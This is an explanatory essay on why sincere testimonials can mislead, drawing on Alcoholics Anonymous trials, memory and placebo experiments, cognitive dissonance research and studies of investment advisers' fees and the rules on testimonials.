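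Suppose researchers encourage 100 drinkers to attend AA and don't encourage another 100. The Incidental Economist's *Alcoholics Anonymous and the Challenge of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2015) uses a hypothetical example in which half of any such group would attend regardless, a quarter would never attend, and a quarter would attend only if encouraged. The table adds invented figures for how many are abstinent a year later.

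| Type of person | Number in each group | Abstinent in encouraged group | Abstinent in other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends regardless | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Never attends | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Attends only if encouraged | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 45 | 40 |

Researchers can't tell which type each person is, so they see only the bottom row and the number who attended. A naive comparison of attenders with non-attenders gives abstinence rates of 56% (70 of 125) and 20% (15 of 75), which makes AA appear to raise abstinence by 36 percentage points. Much of this gap exists because the people who attend regardless had better prospects to begin with.

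The instrumental variable method compares the two groups as the coin created them. Encouragement produced five more abstinent people (45 − 40) and 25 more attenders (75 − 50). If encouragement works only by getting people to attend, those five must be among the 25. The effect of attending is therefore

(difference in abstinence) ÷ (difference in attendance) = 5 ÷ 25 = 20 percentage points

This matches the third row, where attending raises the number abstinent from five to ten out of 25. The calculation gives the right answer without measuring motivation. It also assumes that encouragement doesn't lead anyone to stay away.

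The trial's result applies only to people who attend because they were encouraged to. The 50 who attend regardless do equally well in both groups, so the trial cannot show whether AA helps them. Thirty of them are abstinent, and AA might have caused that for all 30 or for none. These 50 are also the people most likely to become long-standing members and give testimonials.

### What happened when people were nudged towards AA

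Keith Humphreys, Janet Blodgett and Todd Wagner used this method in 2014 to reanalyse American trials that had randomly assigned some patients to treatment designed to get them into AA. They pooled five datasets covering 1,582 patients, according to *Estimating the efficacy of Alcoholics Anonymous without self-selection bias*, a detailed commentary on their work by Drug and Alcohol Findings. Over the first three months, the patients given this treatment attended AA on 18% of days and the others on 6%.

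The trials measured attendance in days, so the method gives an effect per extra meeting. Recovery Research Institute's *Isolating the Effect of Alcoholics Anonymous on Alcohol Consumption* reports that two more meetings a week (28.6% of days) led to abstinence on a further 10.9% of days, or about 3.3 more days a month. The effect was slightly stronger at 15 months.

The difference of 12 percentage points means that encouragement got the average patient to a little under one more meeting a week, not two. At the same rate, that would mean about 1.4 more dry days a month. This gain is modest next to stories like Ali's, but selection by motivation cannot explain it, because patients were randomly assigned to receive encouragement.

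The estimate depends on encouragement having affected drinking only through AA. Drug and Alcohol Findings doubts this, because the encouragement came as a course of professional treatment. Patients who responded well to the treatment might have both drunk less and gone to more meetings, in which case some of the benefit credited to AA came from the treatment. An invitation card with a list of local meetings would have been less likely to affect drinking in other ways, but it would probably also have raised attendance much less.

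The effect did not appear in a sixth set of data, from 774 Project MATCH patients who had just finished intensive treatment, much of it in hospital. Encouragement raised their attendance over the first three months from 28% of days to 40%, the same 12-point increase as in the other trials, but they had no significant gain in abstinence. Humphreys attributes this to the patients' long histories of treatment and AA. More AA could add little for those it had already helped, and was unlikely to start helping those for whom it had failed over many years.

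This is plausible, though according to the Recovery Research Institute, these patients had been going to AA on only 4% of days at the start, compared with 3% in the other trials. They began attending heavily, without any encouragement, only afterwards. Whatever the explanation, they resemble committed members more than any other patients in the six data sets do, and the trial found no benefit to them from going more often. It did not test what would have happened if they had stopped going.

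Earlier attempts to remove selection bias gave mixed results. Drug and Alcohol Findings describes a study of former inpatients that used access to meetings, such as whether patients could drive themselves there, as its instrument. Before correcting for selection, those who went to AA were almost four times as likely to stay abstinent. After the correction, they were only 1.7 times as likely, and chance could have explained the difference. But in another study, of drinkers who had never been treated, the correction doubled AA's apparent effect. The people who chose AA in that study may have been those least able to stop by themselves, which would have made AA look less effective than it was. Neither instrument was as good as random assignment, since owning a car, for example, may affect drinking in ways unrelated to AA.

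### The 2020 review and a newer study

The broadest evidence comes from *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri, 2020), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It covers 27 studies with 10,565 participants. The clearest result is for treatments in which clinicians follow a manual to get patients involved in AA. According to Cochrane, 42% of these patients would remain completely abstinent a year later, compared with 35% of those who received other treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

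That result comes from two randomised trials with 1,936 participants, and the advantage lasted up to three years. About 14 people must receive the AA-based treatment for one more to be abstinent at one year. *Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-Step Facilitation Programs for Alcohol Use Disorder*, a summary of the review, gives a margin of error of about 7 to 91 people, so the benefit could be considerable or very small.

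On other measures, AA-based treatment did about as well as other treatments. Patients who drank had similar amounts on the days they drank, and alcohol caused them a similar amount of trouble. Filter's *So Alcoholics Anonymous Is “Proven” to Work After All?* objects that patients in other treatments had just as many days without drinking over the first year. The review found no clear difference on that measure, but its best estimate favoured AA by 3 percentage points, with a range from 4 points worse to 10 points better, which is too imprecise to show that the two were equal. Matching an established treatment is also a respectable result for a fellowship that charges nothing.

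Humphreys co-wrote both the Cochrane review and the 2014 analysis, so they are not fully independent. Both also concern patients whom professionals steered towards AA. The review attributes the higher abstinence largely to patients staying in AA after treatment ended. That fits the members' account, although the patients who stayed may again be those who were doing well.

In a more recent study without random assignment, AA's apparent advantage shrank within months. Kelly, Boorman and O’Connor (2026), in *A comparison of recovery benefits associated with participation in SMART Recovery, AA*, followed 361 people making a new attempt to deal with a drinking problem. They had chosen AA, SMART Recovery (a non-spiritual alternative), both, or neither. After three months, those who had chosen AA were drinking on 21% of days and those who had chosen neither on 40%. By six months the figures were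 29% and 33%.

The AA group had also been drinking less often at the start, on 39% of days compared with 54%, although its members had more severe symptoms and had been through detoxification far more often. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the gap between the AA group and the group that chose neither was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't overturn the randomised trials. Only 72 people had chosen AA alone, and they had already attended on an average of about 23 days when the study began, so some of the benefit may have come before the first measurement. But a study like this could not have established that AA works.

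It took random assignment to show that the members' praise pointed in the right direction, and the trials also indicate how many grateful members are right. Of every 42 patients who were abstinent a year after AA-based treatment, about 35 would also have been abstinent after another treatment. This assumes that nobody who would have been abstinent after another treatment was drinking after AA-based treatment. All 42 could sincerely say that they owed their recovery to AA, but only about seven needed AA rather than one of the alternatives. More of them might be right if they meant that they would have kept drinking without any help, which these trials did not test.

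## A study-skills course and mislabelled self-help tapes: how people come to remember improvement

Seligman suggested that clients' errors in remembering how they felt before therapy might cancel out. Eleven years before his article, two psychologists had run an experiment in which such errors did not cancel out. People who had taken a course remembered their starting point as lower than they had reported at the time.

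### The study-skills course

Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, worked with university students who wanted to study more effectively. The students rated their study skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a short course or a waiting list. After the course, both groups tried to recall their original ratings.

The students who had taken the course recalled their first ratings as lower than they really were. The waiting-list students also made mistakes, but not consistently in either direction. The course students reported more improvement than the waiting-list students and expected better exam results, but the course made no difference to their grades. About six months later, the course students remembered their grades for that term as better than they had been.

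The improvement a person remembers has two parts:

remembered gain = (later rating − first rating) + (first rating − first rating as recalled)

The first part is the change in what she said about herself, and the second is entirely memory error. The table uses invented figures on a ten-point scale to show how this error can create most of a gain.

| Group | First rating | Later rating | First rating as recalled | Recorded gain | Remembered gain |
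|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Course | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

In this example, 0.8 of the 1.1 points the course appears to have added come from students' lower ratings of their former selves. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between the groups, because students in both groups had wanted help and were randomly assigned to get it first or later.

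Conway and Ross thought that people rarely retrieve an old self-rating from memory and instead infer it from how they are now and how much they think they have changed. A student who feels about average after finishing a course that was supposed to help infers that she used to be below average. Students on the waiting list had no reason to think they had changed, so they assumed they had always been much the same.

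The ordinary belief that courses work is enough to produce this error, even in people with no vanity or stake in the answer. A client who has seen a counsellor for ten years probably holds a similar belief about counselling, and has a much hazier memory of the starting point. The experiment lasted only weeks, though, so it doesn't show how large the error becomes over a decade.

### Tapes with the wrong labels

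Another experiment used subliminal self-help tapes, which did nothing they promised but still convinced many of their users. The tapes carry messages that the listener is not supposed to notice consciously, and their sellers claimed that these could improve memory or raise self-esteem. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave such tapes to 237 people who wanted one of these benefits. Some people got a tape that matched its label. Others thought they had a memory tape but were listening to self-esteem messages, or the reverse.

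Swapping the labels separates the effect of the messages from the effect of believing in them. If the messages worked, people who heard memory messages would do better on memory tests whatever the label said. After a month of use, neither kind of tape had produced its claimed effect. But more than a third of users wrongly believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* describes a similar study at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Listening to the tapes made no difference on any of 14 tests. But volunteers with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as those with "memory" tapes to say their self-esteem had improved.

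Greenwald and colleagues also found that users improved on average in both memory and self-esteem, whichever tape they had. They called this a placebo effect, meaning a real improvement that comes from expecting to improve. But everyone in the experiment had a tape, so nobody knows whether people without one would have improved just as much. They might have, since people often do better on a memory test the second time they take one.

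Merikle and Skanes (1992), in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, did include people without tapes. The participants were overweight women who thought that subliminal tapes might work. One group listened to a manufacturer's weight-loss tapes, another listened to placebo tapes, and a third had no tapes. The researchers weighed everyone once a week for five weeks, and all three groups lost about the same amount of weight. Believing in the tapes therefore did not help the women lose weight, though taking part in a study with weekly weigh-ins may have.

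The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, who worked on the tape experiments, calls the effect of the labels an "illusory placebo effect", according to Steven Kraus, writing for Psychotherapy.net. People's belief in the labels only made them think they had improved, whereas in an ordinary placebo effect the belief does make people better, so a grateful user is right to say that she has improved.

These experiments measure how often users credit a product that doesn't work, which testimonials for counsellors and financial advisers don't show. For the tapes, more than a third of users did so within a month. Deseret News quotes one of the tapes' defenders, George Thompson, as saying that most people who use them feel they are effective. He may well have been right about how they felt, since people who expected nothing wouldn't have bought a tape, and those who felt no effect probably stopped listening.

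Years with a counsellor differ from a month with a tape because a counsellor can notice when something isn't working and change course. Long-term clients also have more opportunities to find out that they were wrong. But they have usually invested far more than tape users, and cognitive dissonance theory predicts that this will make them less willing to admit it.

### Why cost might make people more loyal

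According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, people feel discomfort when they notice that two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, don't fit together, and they try to remove it by changing one of them. "I have paid this man for ten years" fits badly with "he has done nothing for me". A client can't undo the payments, but she can decide that he has helped. Psychologists call this effort justification when people do it to justify the trouble they took.

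In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills tested the idea on 63 college women who had volunteered to join discussions about the psychology of sex. They randomly assigned the women to three conditions. To join the discussions, women in the first had to read aloud 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels in front of the male experimenter. Those in the second read aloud five milder words, and those in the third read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to a recording that she thought was a live discussion by the group she had joined. The recording was about the sexual behaviour of animals, and Aronson and Mills had made it as boring as they could.

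The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Those who took the embarrassing test gave an average total of 195, compared with 171 after the mild test and 167 after no test. The difference between the embarrassing-test and mild-test groups was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. The small difference between the mild-test and no-test groups could easily have been chance. Aronson and Mills concluded that an initiation must be unpleasant enough to count as a real investment, because people can tell themselves that a mild one was no trouble.

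If this applies to advisors, clients should give more praise the more money and effort they have put in. A client who has been through a decade of fees, travel and painful conversations has far more to justify than one who has only had a free trial, and she can't easily dismiss it all as trivial. She also chose to continue each time she booked a session, so she can't blame anyone else for the money and effort she spent.

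The same pattern could arise without self-justification. Aronson and Mills pointed out that a club with a harsh initiation attracts only people who are very keen to join, so its members would like it more anyway. That is why they needed random assignment. Similarly, clients who pay the most for a counsellor may praise her most because they already had the highest opinion of her, or because she is better.

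But the groups differed in more than embarrassment. Obscene passages might have made the women expect a more exciting group, or passing a harder test might have made them proud. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) describes a modified version of the experiment that used electric shocks to rule out such explanations. Severe shocks made people like the group more, but only when they had endured the shocks to get in.

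### Does hardship create loyalty outside the laboratory?

The anthropologist Aldo Cimino and the psychologist Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of recruits through the induction of an American student fraternity. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), they report little support for the idea that harsh treatment binds people to a group. According to a university press release, *Study of fraternity hazing reveals little connection to group solidarity* (2022), recruits filled in five surveys over about ten weeks, which measured solidarity in seven ways. The recruits grew closer to one another and to the fraternity, but this was associated with how much fun they were having rather than how harsh they found the process.

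This is useful evidence because the hardship was real and lasted for weeks. But Cimino and Thomas could not assign recruits to harsher or gentler treatment, and they relied on the recruits' own ratings of harshness. Under dissonance theory, a recruit could justify the ordeal by deciding that it wasn't so bad. If the most loyal recruits did this, they would have reported less harshness, which would hide a link between harshness and loyalty. The fraternity study therefore weakens the case for effort justification without refuting it.

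*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the theory, adds evidence that conscripts did not come to justify their military service in the way the theory might suggest. This evidence is less relevant to people who consult advisors, because conscripts can explain their service by saying that the state forced them, and a client who has paid for ten years of advice can't say that.

### Doubts about the theory itself

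In the most popular kind of dissonance experiment, students write an essay for a policy they oppose. Some are told they are free to refuse, while others are told to write it. According to the theory, students who feel free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should move further towards the position they defended. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. A third group wrote about something else.

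| What students did | Average support for the policy afterwards (1–9) |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, told they could refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for it, simply instructed to | 2.66 |
| Wrote about something else | 2.14 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 1983 study that Vaidis and colleagues based their design on had reported a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten students in each group.

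Writing in favour of the policy shifted opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Dissonance may explain this, since the students who argued against their own views felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others. But the more uncomfortable they felt, the less they supported the policy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had changed their minds to relieve discomfort. They may instead have found some of their own arguments convincing. A lukewarm client who agrees to write a testimonial could become slightly more enthusiastic in the same way.

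Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), an article on the website QOSHE. They object that even the students who were simply instructed felt fairly free, so those students should have changed their minds too. They also cite two reanalyses in which students who felt freer changed their views more.

The first objection has some merit, because the instructed students rated their freedom to decline at only 4.4 out of 9. But students who were told they could refuse rated it at 6.5, and a gap that large should have had some effect if choice matters as much as the theory's supporters claimed. The reanalyses are weaker evidence because nobody assigned students to feel free, and a student who came to agree with her essay may have decided afterwards that she had written it willingly.

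The Harmon-Joneses also point to thousands of other experiments that fit the theory. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics of the replication, Sleegers (2024) answers that much of this research used too few participants and did not follow open-science practices, such as sharing data. If researchers run many small experiments and publish mainly the successes, they can produce many positive results even when the effect is weak. But neither the replication nor this reply shows that effort justification is false, because the 39 laboratories did not test it.

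### The prophecy that failed

The theory's most famous story is less well supported. *When Prophecy Fails*, which Festinger published with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter in 1956, describes followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. In the book's account, when the prediction failed, the committed followers believed more firmly and, for the first time, energetically sought converts. Readers have often taken this as proof that people who have given up enough for a belief will keep it whatever happens.

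In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, which had been sealed in an archive. The group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two most important followers, had sent announcements to editors, and a magazine had printed one in September. The group broke up after the flood failed to come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

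The researchers had also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure, he told Laughead that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." His reply would be a clear example of effort justification if a researcher hadn't been trying to elicit it. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message explaining that the flood had been called off because of the group's goodness.

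Kelly also argues that scholars overestimate how often religious groups outlive a failed prophecy, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that collapse. Diagoras made the same point about the paintings.

But Kelly's evidence doesn't show that believers readily give up on an advisor. Laughead and his wife stopped promoting the prediction but stayed in contact with Martin and kept believing in messages from space. A client may likewise drop one piece of bad advice and still trust the advisor.

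Controlled experiments show that people can misremember where they started and see improvements that a label led them to expect. Some small experiments also support the theory that people value a group more after suffering to join it, but the best field evidence points the other way, so the theory gives listeners less reason to distrust long-term users than its fame suggests. Nobody has shown how much ten years of fees inflates a client's praise, so listeners shouldn't assume that praise from the most expensive advisors' clients is the least reliable.

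### Could the later view be the truer one?

Response shift is a more flattering explanation of the study-skills result. A course may teach people what skill is, so that they judge themselves by a higher standard afterwards. Suppose a student rates her note-taking at 6 out of 10 before a course. The course shows her what good notes look like, and she realises that hers deserved a 3. Her notes have since improved, and she now rates them at 5. Her rating has fallen from 6 to 5, but she is right to say, looking back, that she improved from 3 to 5.

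Long-term clients often say things like "I didn't know how unhappy I was," and they may be right. A record from the time shows how a person judged herself then, and someone who had always been anxious may have called it normal.

Response shift does not fully explain what Conway and Ross found, because they asked students to recall the ratings they had given, not to reassess their old skills. A student who now thinks she deserved a 3 should still be able to say that she wrote down a 6. Some students may have misunderstood the question or let their new opinion influence their answer. But if the course had taught them a lot about studying, we might expect their grades to have improved, and they did not. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because grades over a single term are a crude measure.

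A study could separate the two explanations by asking students both what rating they gave themselves before the course and what rating they now think they deserved then. It could also have them rate the same sample of someone else's notes before and after the course. If they give the sample a 6 the first time and a 4 the second, their standards have risen by about two points. A student whose rating of her own notes fell from 6 to 5 would then have improved by about one point on her original standard, assuming she judges her own notes by the same standard as other people's.

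The best check is to have examiners mark each student's notes from before and after the course without knowing which are which. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a student who now rates her starting skills lower than she did at the time.

| Test | If she has revised her memory | If her standards have risen |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the rating she gave | Recalls it as too low | Recalls it correctly |
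| Marking the same sample again | Gives about the same mark | Gives a lower mark |
| Examiners' marks for her early notes | Higher than her later view implies | Close to her later view |
| A sham course that teaches nothing about studying | She still lowers her starting point | She leaves it unchanged |

Both things can happen to the same person, and the results would then fall somewhere in between. The tests are also harder to run on counselling than on note-taking, because counselling leaves nothing like an old notebook for examiners to mark. The nearest substitute would be diaries or a friend's description from the time.

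## Investment advisers: client trust, measured returns and the law on testimonials

Investment advice, unlike counselling, leaves account statements, so researchers can count part of its benefit in money and set it beside what clients say.

SIFMA, the trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, published *VISTA Investor Survey Finds High Satisfaction and Trust* (2025), which covers more than 2,000 American investors. Satisfaction was close to 90% where an adviser was involved, while about 80% of investors were satisfied with the industry overall. Only the youngest adults, Generation Z, were happier investing by themselves. In the second edition, *The Future of Investment Advice* (2026), investors with advisers again reported the highest satisfaction and trust. The industry sponsored both surveys, but there is little reason to doubt that the clients meant what they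 said. However, clients who had already left their advisers in disappointment would not have lowered the advisers' score.

### Visitors posing as clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested the advice itself by sending trained visitors to financial advisers in the Boston area. The visitors posed as ordinary people with retirement savings to invest. Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, reports more than 250 visits.

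In half of the visits, the visitor expressed a mistaken belief. Some wanted to buy whatever had recently gone up, and others kept their savings in their own employer's shares. The remaining visitors already had the diversified portfolio of index funds, which track the market at low cost, that a textbook would recommend. Because the researchers had chosen each visitor's situation, they knew roughly what good advice would be.

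On average, the advisers failed to correct the mistakes, and they seemed to exaggerate them when this helped sell expensive products. They pushed hard for actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market, in half of the sessions and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, gave better advice than those who were only registered as brokers.

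These were first meetings in one American city, and advisers may treat a client of ten years differently. The study also didn't measure what anyone would have earned. But it suggests how poor advice can produce a satisfied client. Someone who really wanted to buy last year's winners would have heard an expert agree with her and probably felt reassured.

### What Canadian clients paid for

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) used records from four large Canadian financial firms to examine what clients held and paid. The version published in 2017 covers 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients from 1999 to 2012, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

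The researchers found little sign that advisers fitted portfolios to their clients, which is one way they might earn a fee. In the 2014 version, clients' age, income, tolerance for risk and other recorded characteristics explained only 13% of the variation in how much they held in shares. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to 32%. Like-minded clients may have chosen the same advisers, but the adviser still mattered a great deal when the researchers followed clients who had switched from one to another. When advisers had their own portfolios at the firm, those portfolios were the best predictor of what their clients held. A client can't see other clients' portfolios, so she may believe hers was made for her even if they have much the same one.

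The average client paid nearly 2.7% of her assets each year according to the paper's 2014 version, and 2.57% according to the published one. Target-date funds, which automatically move savers out of shares as they approach retirement, cost 1.02%. Before fees, the advisers' portfolios did no better than a passive mix of shares and bonds, so the advisers did not make up the difference by picking better funds or timing the market.

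The advisers did, however, get people to own more shares, which tend to earn more than bonds or cash over the long run. This effect was hard to measure because advised households already differed from others, for example in having about twice the financial assets. Foerster and colleagues therefore used a regulation, announced in 2000, that made it costlier to work as an adviser everywhere in Canada except Quebec. Households outside Quebec became about a tenth less likely to use an adviser, compared with those in Quebec. Foerster and colleagues used this change much as other researchers had used random encouragement to attend AA, and estimated that having an adviser raised the share of a household's financial assets in risky investments by 30 percentage points.

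The method is weaker than a coin toss, since something else may have changed in Quebec at the same time. Like the AA result, the estimate also leaves out the most committed users, who would probably have found an adviser anyway. Taking it at face value, and assuming that shares earn 6% a year more than safe assets, the gain is

0.30 × 6% = 1.8% a year

In the 2014 version, clients paid about 1.7% a year more in fees than they would have in a target-date fund. So they took on considerably more risk and kept almost none of the expected reward. Even this comparison favors the advisers, because a client who would otherwise have left her savings in the bank would have paid no fund fees.

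### Advisers who took their own advice

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to. This suggests that they believed in their advice and weren't recommending expensive funds only for the commissions. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive active funds and diversified too little. After fees, the advisers trailed market benchmarks by about 3% a year, and their clients did similarly. A 2017 draft of the paper covered 3,276 advisers, and CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?* reports that before fees the advisers did slightly worse than their clients.

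The advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure. This suggests that reassuring clients was not their only reason for holding bad portfolios.

This evidence doesn't rule out self-interest among the Boston advisers, who seemed to indulge their clients' mistakes when doing so earned them money. Self-interest and sincere belief may both be at work, because a firm that profits from active funds has good reason to hire people who believe in them. A bad adviser is harder for a client to spot if he is sincere, because he can truthfully tell her that he owns the funds he recommends.

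The advisers were also long-term users of their own advice. They followed markets for a living, could look up every fee and had years of their own results to study, yet most didn't conclude that the approach was costing them money. A client with less time and information is unlikely to judge the advice more accurately.

### Why a client cannot easily tell

Investment returns vary so much from year to year that a steady loss is hard to see. Suppose an adviser's portfolio lags a cheap alternative by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap between them has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The client will see her adviser win in many individual years. To be reasonably sure that the shortfall isn't bad luck, she needs it to be about twice as large as the uncertainty in the average, which takes

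(2 × 4.5 ÷ 1.5)² = 36 years

By then she has probably retired. And this assumes that she compares her portfolio with the alternative every year, which few people do.

Most clients look at whether their money has grown, and when markets rise it grows with almost any adviser. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported record trust in advisers in 2022. According to FStech's *Trust in financial advisers 'high' among investors*, the institute listed strong market performance among the causes.

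The table shows how a fee can do a lot of damage to an account that is growing. The client invests $100,000 and the market returns 6% a year before costs. She pays either 2.5% a year, close to the Canadian average, or 1%, close to the cost of a target-date fund. Her money after n years is

$100,000 × (1 + return − fee)ⁿ

| Years | With a 2.5% fee | With a 1% fee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $119,000 | $128,000 | $9,000 |
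| 10 | $141,000 | $163,000 | $22,000 |
| 15 | $168,000 | $208,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $199,000 | $265,000 | $66,000 |

In the first year the extra fee costs her only $1,500. The fee then grows with the account, and she also loses what that money would have earned. After 20 years she has almost doubled her savings and may well thank her adviser for it, although the missing $66,000 doesn't appear on any statement.

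The fee itself isn't noisy, so a client who knew what she was paying could do this sum on the first day, but many clients don't know. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, surveyed 2,861 people with investments outside retirement accounts. Twenty per cent thought they paid no fees, and another 18% did not know how much they paid. Some of the 20% may be right, for example if they own a few shares and trade them without commission. But 41% of those who owned mutual funds or exchange-traded funds said they paid no fund fees, and nearly all such funds charge them. Funds deduct their fees from the investor's returns instead of sending a bill. In Canada, too, clients rarely pay the adviser directly, because the adviser earns commissions from the funds.

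Telling clients how the adviser gets paid may not be enough. Schoar says Germany required advisers to explain this at the start of a session, with no noticeable effect.

### The case for the "money doctor"

These comparisons apply only if the client would otherwise have bought a cheap, sensible investment. Many people would have left the money in the bank, where $100,000 at 2% interest grows to about $149,000 in 20 years. The client who paid 2.5% a year and ended up with $199,000 is $50,000 better off than that. Her account statement shows $199,000 whichever alternative she would have chosen.

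In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) compare investment managers to doctors, whom patients trust to guide them through something frightening. In their model, trust in a manager makes an investment feel less risky, so an anxious investor becomes willing to hold it. She prefers the manager to investing alone even though his returns after fees are lower than the market's.

A simple sum with invented figures shows how this can be reasonable. Shares earn 4 points a year more than the bank. An anxious saver who owns them alone worries so much that she would give up 5 points a year to be rid of the worry, so she stays in the bank. With an adviser she trusts, the worry costs her only 1 point. If he charges 2.5%, she comes out ahead by half a point:

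4 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5

An index fund that charged 1% would make her more money, but she would have to face the worry alone, which would leave her with 4 − 5 − 1 = −2. A cheaper adviser might not tempt her either. If he charged 1% but she trusted him less, so that her worry counted for 3 points, she would gain nothing by hiring him (4 − 3 − 1 = 0). This is why competition between managers does not push fees down to what the service costs to provide.

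There is some evidence that trust works like this. In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos had people play a game that showed how trustworthy others were, and then let them invest through managers. People took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even when he charged more. *Trust Busting* reports that after a fraud shook investors' trust, they moved money from managers to banks, but managers who also gave financial planning advice lost very little. That fits the theory, although clients who get both services from one firm may also stay because leaving is more trouble.

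The most recent attempt to measure this benefit is *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 37,000 advised Canadian retirees. They kept 60% to 70% of their portfolios in shares even past the age of 80, about twice as much as retirees without advisers. Retired advisers held a similar proportion to the advised retirees. Long-standing clients were also less likely to buy or sell in response to recent market swings. This is an advantage if the adviser caused it, but calmer clients may also stay longer.

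Cole and colleagues then modelled what retirees would lose without advice, assuming that they would be too pessimistic about shares and hold too few. Advice was worth an extra fee of up to 1.5% a year when judged by the retirees' own pessimistic beliefs, which is about how much more advised portfolios cost than target-date funds. It was worth only 0.6% when judged by the historical returns on shares. This lower figure seems the better measure of the financial benefit, and it covers less than half of the extra cost. The model leaves out other things an adviser may do, such as tax planning or persuading people to save more, but it also counts the whole difference between advised and unadvised portfolios as an effect of advice.

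The theory partly supports clients' testimony. A client who says "I sleep better" is reporting a benefit that comparing her returns with an index can't measure. She may also be right that she would never have bought shares alone. But many people now hold shares without an adviser because their employer's pension plan puts them in a target-date fund by default, so the bank account is the wrong comparison for them.

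The theory also predicts that clients will be content with managers who charge high fees and underperform, so their contentment can't show that the fees were worth paying. Trust makes clients feel less at risk without reducing the actual risk. In the model, when clients hold mistaken beliefs, managers pander to those beliefs, as the advisers in Boston seemed to do.

### What the law lets advisers do with praise

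In 1961 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees investment advisers, banned client testimonials from their advertising. Its objection was the one Diagoras made to the paintings. It reasoned that testimonials by their nature stress what is favourable to the adviser and leave out what is not, even if clients send them in unprompted and the adviser prints them in full.

The SEC voted to replace the ban in December 2020. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) cites market developments and regulatory changes since 1961 as the reasons. For example, communications technology had advanced, and people shopping for an adviser had different expectations because they were used to reading reviews of other products and services. None of these reasons resolves the original objection, since a selection of happy clients is no more representative online than in print.

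Deloitte's *SEC Updates Marketing Rule for Investment Advisers* (2020) explains that the new rule lets advisers use testimonials if they meet conditions on disclosure, oversight and disqualification. Advisers must disclose, among other things, whether the person giving the testimonial is a client and whether that person was paid for it. The disqualification rules bar some people with a record of misconduct from giving paid testimonials. The SEC has since relaxed its approach to people under an order from one of the industry's self-regulatory organisations. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling*, the organisation must not have expelled, suspended or barred the person, the person must have complied with the order, and the adviser must disclose the order prominently for ten years.

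These conditions help a reader judge whether the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, but they are much less helpful for detecting honest mistakes. An unpaid client with a clean record who sincerely believes her adviser made her rich would meet them, and a reader still couldn't tell what she paid in fees or how she would have done in an index fund.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising more generally, addresses honest error more directly. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009) are not binding in themselves, but interpret the law to help advertisers comply voluntarily. If an advertisement shows a customer praising how well a product or service performs, the FTC treats it as a claim that the product or service works. The advertiser then needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim itself, and further testimonials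 don't count as that evidence. LegalFix's *Consumer endorsements* reproduces the key sentence, which says that consumer endorsements "themselves are not competent and reliable scientific evidence".

The FTC revised the guides in 2023. The current text (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who says in an advertisement that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points. If the doctor relied only on letters from satisfied consumers, or on a study of rodents, the endorsement would probably be deceptive, and both the doctor and the advertiser would be liable.

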